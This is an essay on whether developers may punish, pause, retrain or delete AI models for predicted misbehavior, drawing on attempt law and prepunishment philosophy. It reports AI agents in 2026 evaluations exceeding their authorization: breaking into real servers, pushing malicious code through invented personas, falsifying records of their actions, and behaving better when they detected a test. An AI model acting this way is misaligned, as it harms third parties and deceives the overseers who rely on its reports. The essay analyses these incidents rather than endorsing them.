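# Punishment, incapacitation, correction and denial of privilege as responses to predicted AI misbehavior

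## The measures, the aims and the question

Companies that build advanced AI systems test each new model before they release it, and often afterwards. Sometimes the results suggest that the model would misbehave, for example by lying about its work or breaking into computers. The company then has to decide what to do about conduct that may not have happened yet. It can train the model further, restrict its access, suspend it, keep it off the market or destroy it. Human institutions face similar decisions when they detain a defendant before trial, quarantine a traveler or refuse an applicant a license. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over which of these steps require a past offence and which can be justified by a prediction. The same argument now arises for AI systems, but nobody knows whether such a system can be treated unjustly.

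### How developers flag a system

A flag is a finding that a system is likely enough to misbehave to call for a response. The evidence can come from tests, from the system's internals or from its record. Many flags come from behavioral tests. In an audit with Petri, an automated testing tool, one AI model invents a situation, talks with the tested model over several turns and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) explains that developers publish the findings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release.

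Other simulations start from real use. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers take recent conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's answer, have the new model write its own, and count how often the new answers go wrong. For agents, which act through software tools, another model imitates the tools so that the test doesn't affect any live system.

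Researchers can also use interpretability, the study of the computations that produce a model's output. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware, as it acted, that the actions were transgressive, which a test of behavior alone could not have established.

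Capability thresholds work differently because they concern what a model could do, whether or not it would do it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This ability is not evidence of misbehavior, but it makes any misbehavior more dangerous, so a sensible developer would tolerate a lower probability of it. OpenAI accordingly added an alignment evaluation that can block a model of this class from use even inside the company.

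Flags rest on imprecise predictions. When OpenAI checked its simulations against what its models later did, using about 1.3 million conversations, it found a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Errors at the extremes can be roughly ten times larger, and the method cannot measure behavior rarer than about one message in 200,000. Most evaluations are less reliable. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, fault them for covering too little, using unrepresentative cases and being recognizable as tests. The last fault is serious because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified traditional evaluations as evaluations almost every time, compared with 5.1% of the time for simulated traffic and 5.4% for real traffic.

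*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports experiments in which the same scaffold (the software and instructions around a model) raised one model's score to the maximum and left another's unchanged. On that evidence, a flag applies to a model in a particular setup, and a developer can only guess whether it holds in a different one.

A developer cannot decide whether to respond from a score alone. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many alerts for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an improvement, but whether it is good enough depends on what the developer plans to do with the model and what the developer thinks a response is for.

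### Measures and aims

A measure is what the developer does to the system. The five considered here are retraining, restriction, pause, non-deployment and deletion. Developers often combine them. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, initially limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers, and set up monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity. The company went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and chose not to release it, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Unlike the other four measures, deletion destroys the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, so the developer can't reverse it the way it can lift a pause.

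An aim is the purpose someone offers to justify a measure. Retribution imposes a burden on the system because the system deserves one for a wrong. Deterrence threatens agents with a burden they will want to avoid, so that they commit fewer wrongs. Incapacitation takes away the ability or the opportunity to do harm, whatever the system wants or deserves. Correction changes the system so that it no longer tends to do the wrong; in people, this is usually called rehabilitation. Denial of privilege withholds or withdraws a permission the system had no claim to.

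Writers on the punishment of AI usually work with a shorter list. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) names retribution, reform and deterrence, and adds an expressive purpose. Punishing an AI system can announce that a community disowns what the system did. When misbehavior is only predicted, expression raises the same problem as retribution, since a community can hardly disown a deed that nobody has done, so it needs no separate treatment here. Incapacitation and denial of privilege do need separate treatment, because neither has to involve punishment, if punishment is roughly a burden that an authority imposes on someone for an offence. For example, health officials can quarantine a traveler without accusing him of an offence.

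### One pause, five defenses

A single measure can serve any of several aims, so an observer can infer little about its justification from its name. In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished training a model for long tasks, such as rebuilding a company's software over many hours. From its tests, the developer predicts that the model will exceed its authorized scope in 3% of long tasks by opening files or using passwords that its instructions forbid. No customer has used the model yet. The developer pauses it, keeping the weights and running no copies, and five people defend the decision.

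One of them thinks the model overstepped in the tests and deserves to be switched off for it. Another hopes that this model and others like it will overstep less if they lose running time when they do. A third points out that a model that is switched off cannot open anyone's files. A fourth wants time to retrain it. The fifth says that the model never had any claim to run, and that the developer runs only models that meet its standard. All five would switch the model off on the first day, but they agree on very little about what should happen after that.

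| Ground for the pause | How long it should last | Evidence it needs | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retribution | In proportion to the wrong | That the model did a wrong and can deserve a burden | The term runs out, whether or not the model has changed |
| Deterrence | Long enough to outweigh what an agent would gain by overstepping | That agents know of the threat, want to avoid the pause and adjust their conduct | A longer pause would discourage nobody further |
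| Incapacitation | As long as the danger lasts | How often the model would overstep, with what harm, and whether a milder restriction would do | The risk falls, or a narrower safeguard contains it |
| Correction | As long as retraining takes | What causes the fault, and that training can remove it | New tests show that the tendency has gone |
| Denial of privilege | Indefinitely, by default | That the model falls short of the standard for running | The model meets the standard |

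Suppose retraining works within four days, and good new tests find almost no overstepping. Defenders of correction and of incapacitation would then want the pause lifted, but a defender of retribution may well object that the model has not served its time. Suppose instead that a year of retraining fails, and the model still oversteps in 3% of long tasks. Those who relied on incapacitation would keep it off, but anyone who relied on retribution alone would have to restart it once it had served a proportionate term.

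The 3% forecast also matters more for some aims than for others. If customers would give the model 10,000 long tasks a day, the forecast implies 300 violations daily. An error of the median size that OpenAI reports would put the true number between 200 and 450, and a tenfold error would put it between 30 and 3,000. (OpenAI measured its errors mostly on chat messages, so these figures are only illustrative.) This uncertainty matters a great deal for incapacitation, because a restriction that would be excessive for 30 minor violations a day might be too weak for 3,000. It hardly matters for retribution, because what the model deserves today doesn't depend on how often it would overstep next month. A defender of retribution needs to show instead that what happened in the tests was a wrong, which is disputed.

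In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), participants wanted to punish automated agents for legal offences, even though they doubted that the punishment would achieve retribution or deterrence. They did think that AI systems and robots could learn from their mistakes, which is a reason for correction. Deterrence is difficult in practice because a threat works only on an agent that minds the burden. *Till I can get my satisfaction* raises the worry that developers would have to build an aversion to punishment into AI systems, and that this might also give the systems a capacity to suffer. The paper also notes that punishing an AI system might deter developers of such systems, even if it has no effect on the system itself.

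Real pauses also differ in their reasons. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. In November 2026, the company delayed early training of its next model by six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the six-week delay as proactive and said no particular safety or security risk had prompted it (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). He said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

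Retribution cannot explain the November delay, since the model whose training Anthropic postponed had not yet done anything. The stated purpose was to gain time for protective work, which is why the delay could be extended if that work was unfinished. The purpose of the earlier pause is less clear. It followed actual incidents, but that does not show that anyone meant it as retribution, since a company may also pause to prevent another incident.

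### The question

Does acting on each aim require an enacted wrong, meaning a wrongful act that the system has already performed? There are three possible answers. An aim may require one by definition, as a refund requires a purchase. A shop that gives money to someone who bought nothing has not made a refund, even an improper one. An aim may instead require one morally, as a police search may require a warrant. Police who search a house without the warrant they need have still searched it, but they should not have. Or an aim may not require an enacted wrong at all, just as a bank can refuse a loan to someone who has never defaulted.

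The definitional and moral answers have different implications for a developer that acts on a forecast alone. If an aim requires by definition that a wrong has already been committed, a developer that claims that aim has misdescribed what it is doing, though some other aim might still justify the same measure. If the requirement is moral, the developer has described its action correctly but needs an argument for overriding the objection, perhaps based on the scale of the harm it hopes to prevent.

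If the answer is no for one aim, another aim may still justify the measure. In the invented case, the pause could be right even if the defender of retribution is wholly mistaken, as long as incapacitation or correction supports it. But the developer must not justify the pause on one ground and then set its length by another.

### Whether anything is owed to the system

Whether these measures can wrong an AI system depends on whether it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally in their own right. If it is not, nobody owes it anything, and the developer may pause or delete it as freely as any other software.

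Careless flags are still unacceptable, because people suffer the consequences. A mistaken pause deprives users of a tool they may depend on, and Amodei called the setbacks of November "costly delays". Restrictions can also affect particular people. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more conservatively when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk, and such a user can reasonably ask how accurate the flag is, whatever the truth about the model.

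If the system may be a moral patient, each measure needs a justification that someone could address to it, such as "you did this", "we cannot otherwise protect people from what you would do", or "you never had a claim to be deployed". These justifications depend on different facts, and a system that had done nothing could reject the first.

Philosophers disagree about whether computers could have such interests at all, and much of the dispute concerns consciousness. Computational functionalists hold that the mind is a kind of computation, which could run on silicon as well as in a brain. Biological naturalists hold that feeling and experience are biological processes, in which case today's machines have none. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that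 such systems are possible in principle and 20% that someone will have created one by 2030. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find the idea plausible or important. Respondents showed little agreement on whether work on AI safety would conflict with concern for the welfare of AI systems.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that the dispute need not be settled first, because a system merits moral consideration if the evidence leaves a non-negligible probability that it is a moral patient. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, whose makers subject her to routine AI safety work, and they list ten wrongs that this work could involve. Several correspond to the measures above: retraining to brainwashing, restriction to confinement or the stunting of her abilities, and deletion to wrongful destruction.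 The list has no separate entry for non-deployment, but it does cover testing. Emma's makers watch her constantly and deceive her about whether she is at large, so obtaining a flag might itself wrong her. Bradley and Saad do not claim that such treatment could never be justified, but they place a heavy burden of argument on whoever imposes it.

They object to confining Emma because confinement wrongs innocent human prisoners, and Emma is innocent. An opponent can reply that the law already confines people who have done nothing wrong. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, cite quarantine, involuntary commitment and pre-trial detention as models for suspending a dangerous AI system that has rights. They judge that current language models do not meet the leading criteria for legal personhood, and they write about systems that may come later. One criterion they propose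 is a robust inclination to act on appropriate moral principles. Under that criterion, a sufficiently bad flag would count against the system being a person at all, but it would not change the system's capacity to suffer, if it had one.

Others oppose AI rights out of concern for safety. According to Alexander and Simon, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark worry that rights would obstruct people who need to switch off a dangerous system. Someone could accept this objection to legal rights and still believe that an AI system can suffer. The objection also doesn't settle what a developer would owe to a system that has no legal rights but might have interests, and that has so far only given its testers cause for concern.

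## What counts as a wrong already done

Testers may be concerned by anything from an ability that a system has never used to a break-in at a real company. Much of what developers find lies between "predicted" and "enacted" misbehavior. The table is ordered from capability alone to acts against real people. The last row is an exception because it covers acts by another copy of the system, which are only grounds for predicting what this copy will do.

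| What the developer finds | What the system has done so far | What remains a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability | Shown that it can do something | Whether it would ever do it |
| A statistical disposition | Produced samples from which testers estimate a rate | How often it would misbehave in use |
| A plan in the system's reasoning | Written down what it might do | Whether it would carry out the plan |
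| A harmful act in a test it recognizes as a test | Gone through the motions | Whether it would treat a real victim the same way |
| A harmful act in a test it takes to be real | Everything the offence needs except a victim | Whether it would do it again |
| A harmful act against real third parties | Harmed someone, or tried to | Whether it would do it again |
| A harmful act by another copy of the same weights | Nothing | Whether this copy would do the same |

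The ability to do wrong does not by itself give anyone grounds for complaint. For example, a locksmith who could open every door on a street has not burgled any of the houses. The 3% forecast for the paused model describes a statistical disposition, and the model has not decided to overstep in any particular task.

A plan is closer to an act than a prediction is. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it. But plans often come to nothing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), outside researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, but only about 7% of the transcripts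 contained falsified entries. The investigators think both figures are probably too low.

A model's written reasoning is also an uncertain guide to why it acts. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, treat it as the system's account of itself, not a report of its motives. When they write that an agent "believed" something, they mean that its written reasoning contained the belief, and make no claim about a mind. This is a sensible way to read words like "believed" when they are used about any of these agents.

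### What the law of attempts requires

Criminal courts face a similar problem with people who begin a crime and do not finish it. Many US states have borrowed their rules from the Model Penal Code, a model statute for legislators. Under section 5.01, an attempt requires an intention to commit the crime and a "substantial step" toward it. *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment* (Greene, 2022) quotes the Code's examples, which include lying in wait for the victim, unlawfully entering the place where the crime is to happen, and possessing materials for which the person has no lawful use in the circumstances. Someone who completely and voluntarily gives up the plan has a defense, but not if they gave up because the crime turned out to be harder than expected.

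Neither a capability nor a disposition would count as an attempt, since a 3% rate of misbehavior is not an intention to misbehave. A plan might show intention, but an attempt also requires a step toward carrying it out. For example, an agent that writes that it could use a colleague's password has done less than one that has copied the password for later use.

Tests also raise the problem of impossible attempts. A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket has still attempted theft, and most people would not excuse him because it was empty. People are less sure about someone who buys a voodoo doll to kill a neighbor. The Code rejects impossibility as a defense in both cases, except where the completed act would not have been a crime.

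A fictional victim in an evaluation is much like the empty pocket a pickpocket reaches into. If the system believes the victim is real, intends the harm and does everything it thinks the harm requires, then by the standards of attempt law it has already committed a wrong, and the developer's finding is more than a forecast. If the system recognizes the test, it is closer to an actor who stabs a colleague with a stage knife without intending to hurt anyone.

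Developers often cannot tell whether a model took a situation to be real or believed it was a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was aware of being evaluated in a significant share of cases and did not always say so. A transcript in which the model never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that it took the situation to be real.

### Punishing what someone would have done

Prepunishment is punishing a person for an offence before they have committed it. In the standard example, which the philosopher Christopher New introduced in 1992, traffic police know that a driver will speed tomorrow and write the ticket today. Most philosophers who replied to New thought this would be wrong, and all of them assumed it was imaginary. Greene argues that some courts already prepunish people when they convict them of attempts.

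Greene compares two versions of a story. In the first, mutants who can reliably foresee the future report that John will soon murder his former wife, Joan, and police arrest him at his apartment for "future murder". In the second, John's friends report the plot, detectives follow him to Joan's house and arrest him as he approaches with a gun, and a court convicts him of attempted murder. Greene says the authorities in both stories act on the belief that John would have killed Joan if nobody had stopped him. The evidence comes from different sources, but Greene thinks only its quality matters.

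Whether the second John is punished for the same thing as the first depends on how we interpret attempt law. Under what Greene calls the actual interpretation, the crime is the intention and the step. Under the counterfactual interpretation, the crime is what John would have done, and the intention and the step are evidence of it.

Several features of the law fit the counterfactual interpretation. A later change of heart can cancel an attempt, which would be odd if the step were itself the crime. The Code also recommends grading most attempts as seriously as the completed crime, and prosecutors never charge an attempt alongside the completed crime, although in most jurisdictions they can add a charge of conspiracy. Greene admits that a defender of the actual interpretation can explain all of this. For example, giving up the plan might excuse a wrong without erasing it, and the rules on sentences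 and charges might have practical reasons. Better evidence comes from some jurisdictions that replace the substantial step with a test of whether the defendant would probably have gone on if nobody had interrupted. Greene needs only some convictions to fit the counterfactual interpretation.

This establishes that courts sometimes care what a defendant would have done, but not that they punish him for it. Greene considers a mixed view, on which courts punish the actual step but only when the person would have gone on to commit the crime. He replies that one could equally well say courts punish the crime the person would have committed, but only when he has taken an actual step. The statutes hardly help to choose between these views. Under both, however, a court cannot convict someone who has taken no step. The step is mere evidence only under the pure counterfactual interpretation, so only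 there could a good enough forecast in principle replace it. That interpretation would matter most to AI developers, who have many forecasts, but it has the least support in existing law.

Suppose an agent in an evaluation manages the accounts of an invented charity and takes its money to meet a sales target. The agent's reasoning treats the charity as real. On the actual interpretation this is an attempt, since the agent meant to take the money and did all it could to take it. The counterfactual interpretation gives the same answer if the agent would have robbed a real charity. The case is in one way stronger than the case against John, because nobody stopped the agent and we don't have to guess whether it would have gone through with the act, although Joan was in danger and no real charity was.

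Suppose the agent writes that the charity is probably invented and takes the money anyway. On the actual interpretation, it has attempted little or nothing, because it did not mean to rob anyone. On the pure counterfactual interpretation, it could still be guilty if it would also have robbed a real charity. That is hard to accept, because a man who robs banks in a video game has not attempted a robbery, even if he would rob a real bank given the chance, although the police might reasonably watch him.

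Developers, unlike courts, can also run the same case again. After one of its models attacked real systems during tests, Anthropic repeated the situation. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%. Repeated runs give a frequency, whereas a court has to treat "he would have done it" as either true or false. A court that asked what would *probably* have happened would condemn Mythos 5 and acquit the newer models, even in the runs where they did the harm.

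### The incidents of 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran one challenge 122 times across seven models, having deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, took 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35, took the other two in a single run.

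In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. These were all acts against real targets. The main attempt failed because the maintainer refused the code, not because the agent gave up, so it still counts as a wrong already done. The agent also considered continuing under a new identity, but that was only a plan and is evidence of what it might have done next.

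AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test. It cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed. The worst of the 19 actions is therefore still unclassified on the question that matters most to attempt law.

The test itself partly explains the misbehavior. AISI had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising, given the open internet and the missing filters. But those conditions applied to all 122 runs, and AISI found no such action in 112 of them. Some agents also misbehaved with correct instructions. Even if the attacks were predictable, the agents still carried them out. The set-up matters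 more to the forecast, which may not carry over to ordinary use.

The attack on Hugging Face was much larger. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations of several models with fewer safeguards than its customers get. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Those acts were complete, so we don't need the law of attempts to classify them.

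The transcripts also contain evidence of intention. Of 533 agents active on the board at the time, over 90% quickly joined in, and METR's investigators concluded that agents knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might lead to a solution. Another held back at first but proceeded when a fellow agent posted "GO", and a few refused.

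The attack's implications for future conduct are less clear. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such tests, and found that the tendency could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. A developer predicting what customers would experience should give that result more weight than the 700 attackers, though it doesn't change what those attackers did.

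In an impossible attempt, the offender believes in a victim who does not exist. Anthropic's incidents are the reverse, because the models had grounds for believing that their real victims did not exist. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, forming three incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. A later review found a fourth incident. The prompts in the first three said that everything was a simulation and that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access open.

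The three models differed in what they did as the evidence mounted:

- Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs. In all four it eventually recognized that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. It had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation.
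- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Opus 4.7 comes closest to a deliberate offense, though in two runs it may have thought it had permission. The research model partly meets the defense of renunciation, since it stopped voluntarily and for the right reason. But that defense applies only to unfinished offenses, and the model had already broken in.

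Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. An honest mistake about the facts is often a defense to a charge that requires intention, but it is a weaker defense to a charge of recklessness, which in criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. After further assessment, it identified two recurring problems in the models: biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to dismiss signs that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that in follow-up experiments Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. If so, that is some reason to doubt its claim that it was mistaken.

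### Wrongs, or departures from rules

A harmful act is not always a wrong. Lemieux and Abouzeid of Georgetown University call these AI systems "deviant, not criminal", arguing that "crime" implies an intent and culpability the systems do not have. By deviance they mean breaking a rule held by a particular audience, such as the developer, the user or an outsider whose systems the agent touched. Whether an act is deviant can therefore depend on the audience. AISI had given its agents no specific rule against manipulating people, but GitHub, the website where much of this happened, confirmed that some of their actions violated its terms of service.

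The paper covers 18 incidents and rates separately how sure one can be that an autonomous agent acted and how sure one can be about why. For the AISI, Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the first rating is high and the second only medium. The distinction is useful because Anthropic changed its explanation within weeks, though nobody has doubted that Claude took the actions. In the Hugging Face case, the company's own analysts inferred that the agents were trying to steal answers, whereas METR's investigators thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Lemieux and Abouzeid do not blame the systems, and say that developers, evaluators, operators and platforms have the duty to prevent such incidents.

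Their case for denying intent is weaker than their case for separating the two questions. They decline to infer mental states from written reasoning, which is a reason to leave the question of intent open, yet they state that the systems lack criminal intent. The agents at Hugging Face chose means to a goal, changed those means when blocked, and sometimes noted that they had no authority. Under attempt law, that looks a good deal like intention.

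An agent is presumably culpable, and so could deserve a burden, only if it can understand that an act is wrong and refrain for that reason. One agent declined to join the attack, calling it "clearly unethical" and writing "We won't". The 2026 record does not settle whether this shows some grasp of morality or only that training made such sentences, and the conduct that goes with them, more likely.

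"Harmful departure from a rule" is therefore the safer description of what happened. It is enough for a developer that wants to predict or prevent the next incident, but claiming that a model deserves to be paused requires more.

### Whose act it was

Even if one of these acts was a wrong, it is unclear who did it. Each agent was an instance, meaning one run of a model with its own task and record of events. Thousands of instances can run on the same weights, and a company may sell several models with different weights under one family name. The wrongdoer might be the instance, the weights or the whole family of models.

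The instance is the natural candidate for the wrongdoer, because it formed the plan and carried it out. Other instances of the same model often did neither. If each of AISI's 10 runs involved only the model under test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs and none in the other 34. Anyone who attributes the conduct in those 9 runs to the weights must also attribute the conduct in the other 34 to them.

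But instances of a model are not as separate as human offenders. METR describes an agent that was running short of budget and passed its notes to a new agent with the same task, which then directed hundreds of others. At AISI, later agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one. Instances also don't last. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped running early on July 12, and OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20, by which time none were left to be held responsible.

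Blaming the weights for what one instance did, and then burdening every later instance, comes close to prepunishing the later ones. The weights do last, and they carry the tendencies that training has produced. When over 90% of 533 agents join an attack, the cause probably lies in something they share, though the agents were also urging one another on. But this is an argument about disposition. A copy that would have joined the attack, had it been there, satisfies Greene's counterfactual without having taken any step toward joining.

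Blaming the model line is even harder to defend, because it holds one model responsible for what another did. Anthropic calls all three of its models Claude, but one of them stopped when it saw that its target was real and another did not.

A developer can still treat one copy's act as strong evidence about the other copies. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that had led the attack. This made sense as a precaution because a new instance would have started with the same tendencies, even though the instances it prevented had not attacked anyone.

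## Retribution and punishment before the act

OpenAI's quarantine of those weights resembled a punishment in some ways. The company acted deliberately, after a harmful act, and the model lost the chance to run, if a model can lose such a thing. But the owner of a dog that has bitten someone may shut it in the yard without meaning to punish it. We need to know what makes a measure a punishment before we ask whether a developer could punish a model on a forecast alone.

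### What makes a burden a punishment

The usual definition comes from three philosophers, Antony Flew, Stanley Benn and H. L. A. Hart, who worked it out in the 1950s. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, adopt Hart's version, which has five conditions:

- The treatment involves pain or something else that people normally consider unpleasant.
- It responds to an offence against legal rules.
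- It falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that person's own offence.
- Human beings other than the offender impose it intentionally.
- They act with the authority of the legal system whose rules the offence broke.

Under this definition, a state that detains a mentally ill man because he is dangerous does not punish him, since it is not responding to an offence. Jailing the wrong man for a robbery is unjust, but it is still punishment because he is a "supposed" offender.

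Strictly speaking, a developer cannot punish a model, because a developer is not a court and its instructions are not laws. But people also say that schools punish pupils and clubs punish members. A developer could punish a model in this looser sense, as the authority that makes and enforces the rules.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that Hart's definition left out condemnation. A parking fine is an unpleasant consequence that an authority intentionally imposes for an offence, yet few people think worse of the driver for it. Feinberg called such consequences penalties and held that punishment, such as a prison sentence, also condemns. Abbott and Sarch think that Hart's word "offence" already implies condemnation. They follow the legal philosopher Antony Duff, for whom convicting someone of an offence marks him out as culpable.

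A company can lock away a model's weights without condemning anything, just as a carmaker can recall cars without condemning them. The pause in the invented case would be a punishment only if the developer imposed it for a wrong and meant it as blame.

### The argument for waiting

Retribution is easiest to see when punishment would do no other good. Abbott and Sarch imagine a man who murdered someone decades ago and is now too frail to hurt anyone. The state can punish him in secret, so punishing him would deter nobody. If there is still a reason to punish him, it is that he deserves it.

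A reason of that kind appears to require a wrong in the past. The argument runs as follows:

1. Retribution burdens someone because he deserves it for a particular wrong.
2. He deserves a burden for a wrong only if he is guilty of it.
3. Nobody is guilty of a wrong that he has not yet committed.
4. So nobody deserves a burden for a wrong that he has not yet committed.
5. It is unjust to punish people who do not deserve it.
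6. So it is unjust to punish people, as retribution, for wrongs they have not yet committed.

Philosophers call the ban on undeserved punishment the desert constraint. Most people find it obvious, and Kant argued for it on the grounds that punishing an innocent person to benefit society uses that person merely as a means. Some Kantians allow no exceptions, while others think a large enough benefit could outweigh the injustice. A developer that feared a catastrophe might appeal to the more lenient view, but it would then be claiming that safety matters more than desert, not that the model deserved the pause.

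Most of the dispute concerns guilt, and defining punishment would settle very little of it. Hart's conditions for punishment seem to exclude ticketing a driver today for speeding tomorrow, because the police do not suppose that he has offended yet. But a defender of early punishment could stop calling the ticket a punishment and still ask whether it is fair to do to the driver today what would be fair the day after tomorrow.

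### Algy's ticket

In New's example, as Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells it, a driver named Algy radios a policeman named Ben and offers to pay a speeding ticket if Ben writes it before the offence. If Ben waits until afterwards, Algy will flee the country. Ben writes the ticket with the next day's date, Algy's wife hands over a check, and Ben cashes it. At 10:31 the next morning Algy speeds, just as the ticket describes. New concluded in 1992 that perhaps we refrain from prepunishing people only because we don't know enough about what they will do, and that morality might permit prepunishment.

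According to Lake's article on the debate, New answers the natural objection that Ben has fined an innocent man by saying that it confuses two rules. The narrower rule forbids punishing a person for a crime he never commits, and the stricter one also forbids punishing him for a crime he will commit but hasn't yet. Ben has not broken the narrower rule, which hardly anyone would reject. The stricter rule is less obvious, and it should make retributivists somewhat uncomfortable, because obeying it here lets Algy escape punishment altogether. New's retributivist thinks that a wrong creates a moral imbalance which punishment corrects. *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012) points out that nothing in this idea determines whether the wrong or the punishment must come first.

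Kaiserman simplifies the story in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* (2023). His Algy does not agree to anything, and Kaiserman replaces the fine with a night in jail because a fine paid in advance looks too much like a fee. Lake worries that any advance punishment would look like a fee. If criminals pay a debt to society, someone who has already paid seems to have bought the right to commit the crime. Kaiserman replies that punishing a thief beforehand would no more make the theft permissible than punishing him afterwards does. His argument is stronger than Lake's, at least if punishment involves condemnation, because a court can hardly condemn an act while permitting it.

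Saul Smilansky made a more serious objection in 1994. He accepted that Ben might know beyond reasonable doubt that Algy would speed. But he argued that until Algy speeds, there is a "window of moral opportunity" in which Algy can still decide not to. Punishing him during that time treats him as an object whose movements we have calculated rather than as a person who makes choices.

New replied in 1995 that Ben shows Algy more respect by taking his declared intention seriously. If Ben knows that Algy will not change his mind, giving him time to do so is an empty gesture. Philosophical Disquisitions finds this persuasive, because Smilansky's kind of respect seems to involve hoping that Algy is too weak-willed to do what he has decided. New also observed that we punish companies, whose agency differs from ordinary people's, so respect for personal choice cannot be a condition of all punishment.

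Kaiserman also compares the case to time travel. Suppose Algy has already sped, and has a time machine that he could use to go back and burn his car before the offence, but won't. In a sense he can still prevent his crime, but nobody would say that Ben must therefore leave him unpunished. Being able to escape guilt does not protect a person from punishment if he will not use that ability.

This shows that Smilansky's window cannot be the whole explanation, but it leaves out Algy's point of view. Lake argues that an offender should at least in principle be able to see his punishment as reasonable, which is one reason the law makes special provision for people who cannot understand what they did. On the evening before, Algy still has to decide whether to speed, so he cannot treat the question as settled the way Ben does. Lake admits that the objection is weaker when the person already intends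 the crime, and strongest when he neither intends it nor knows about it.

The paused model has not received the tasks and does not know about its violations. It does not intend or plan them, and it has declared no intention that anyone could respect. Even if New is right about Algy, his reply does not extend to a system that testers have flagged only for a statistical disposition.

### Deserving something for what one will do

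The premise that nobody is guilty in advance gets much of its support from a broader principle, which Kaiserman calls Backwards-Looking. It holds that what a person deserves at a given time can depend on what he has done or suffered up to then, but never on what he will do or suffer later. Kaiserman's main counterexample comes from the philosopher Fred Feldman. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission seems to deserve honors before he leaves, since he won't be alive to receive them afterwards. New had used a similar case, in which Japan's government decorates kamikaze pilots before they fly.

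If the soldier backs out at the last minute, many people would say that he never deserved the honors, however sincere he was when he volunteered. If they are right, whether he deserved the honors depended on the mission, and he had not already earned them by volunteering, as one could argue. Kaiserman gives an everyday example of a security guard who apologizes before searching someone's bag. If the guard then decides not to search it, the apology was unnecessary.

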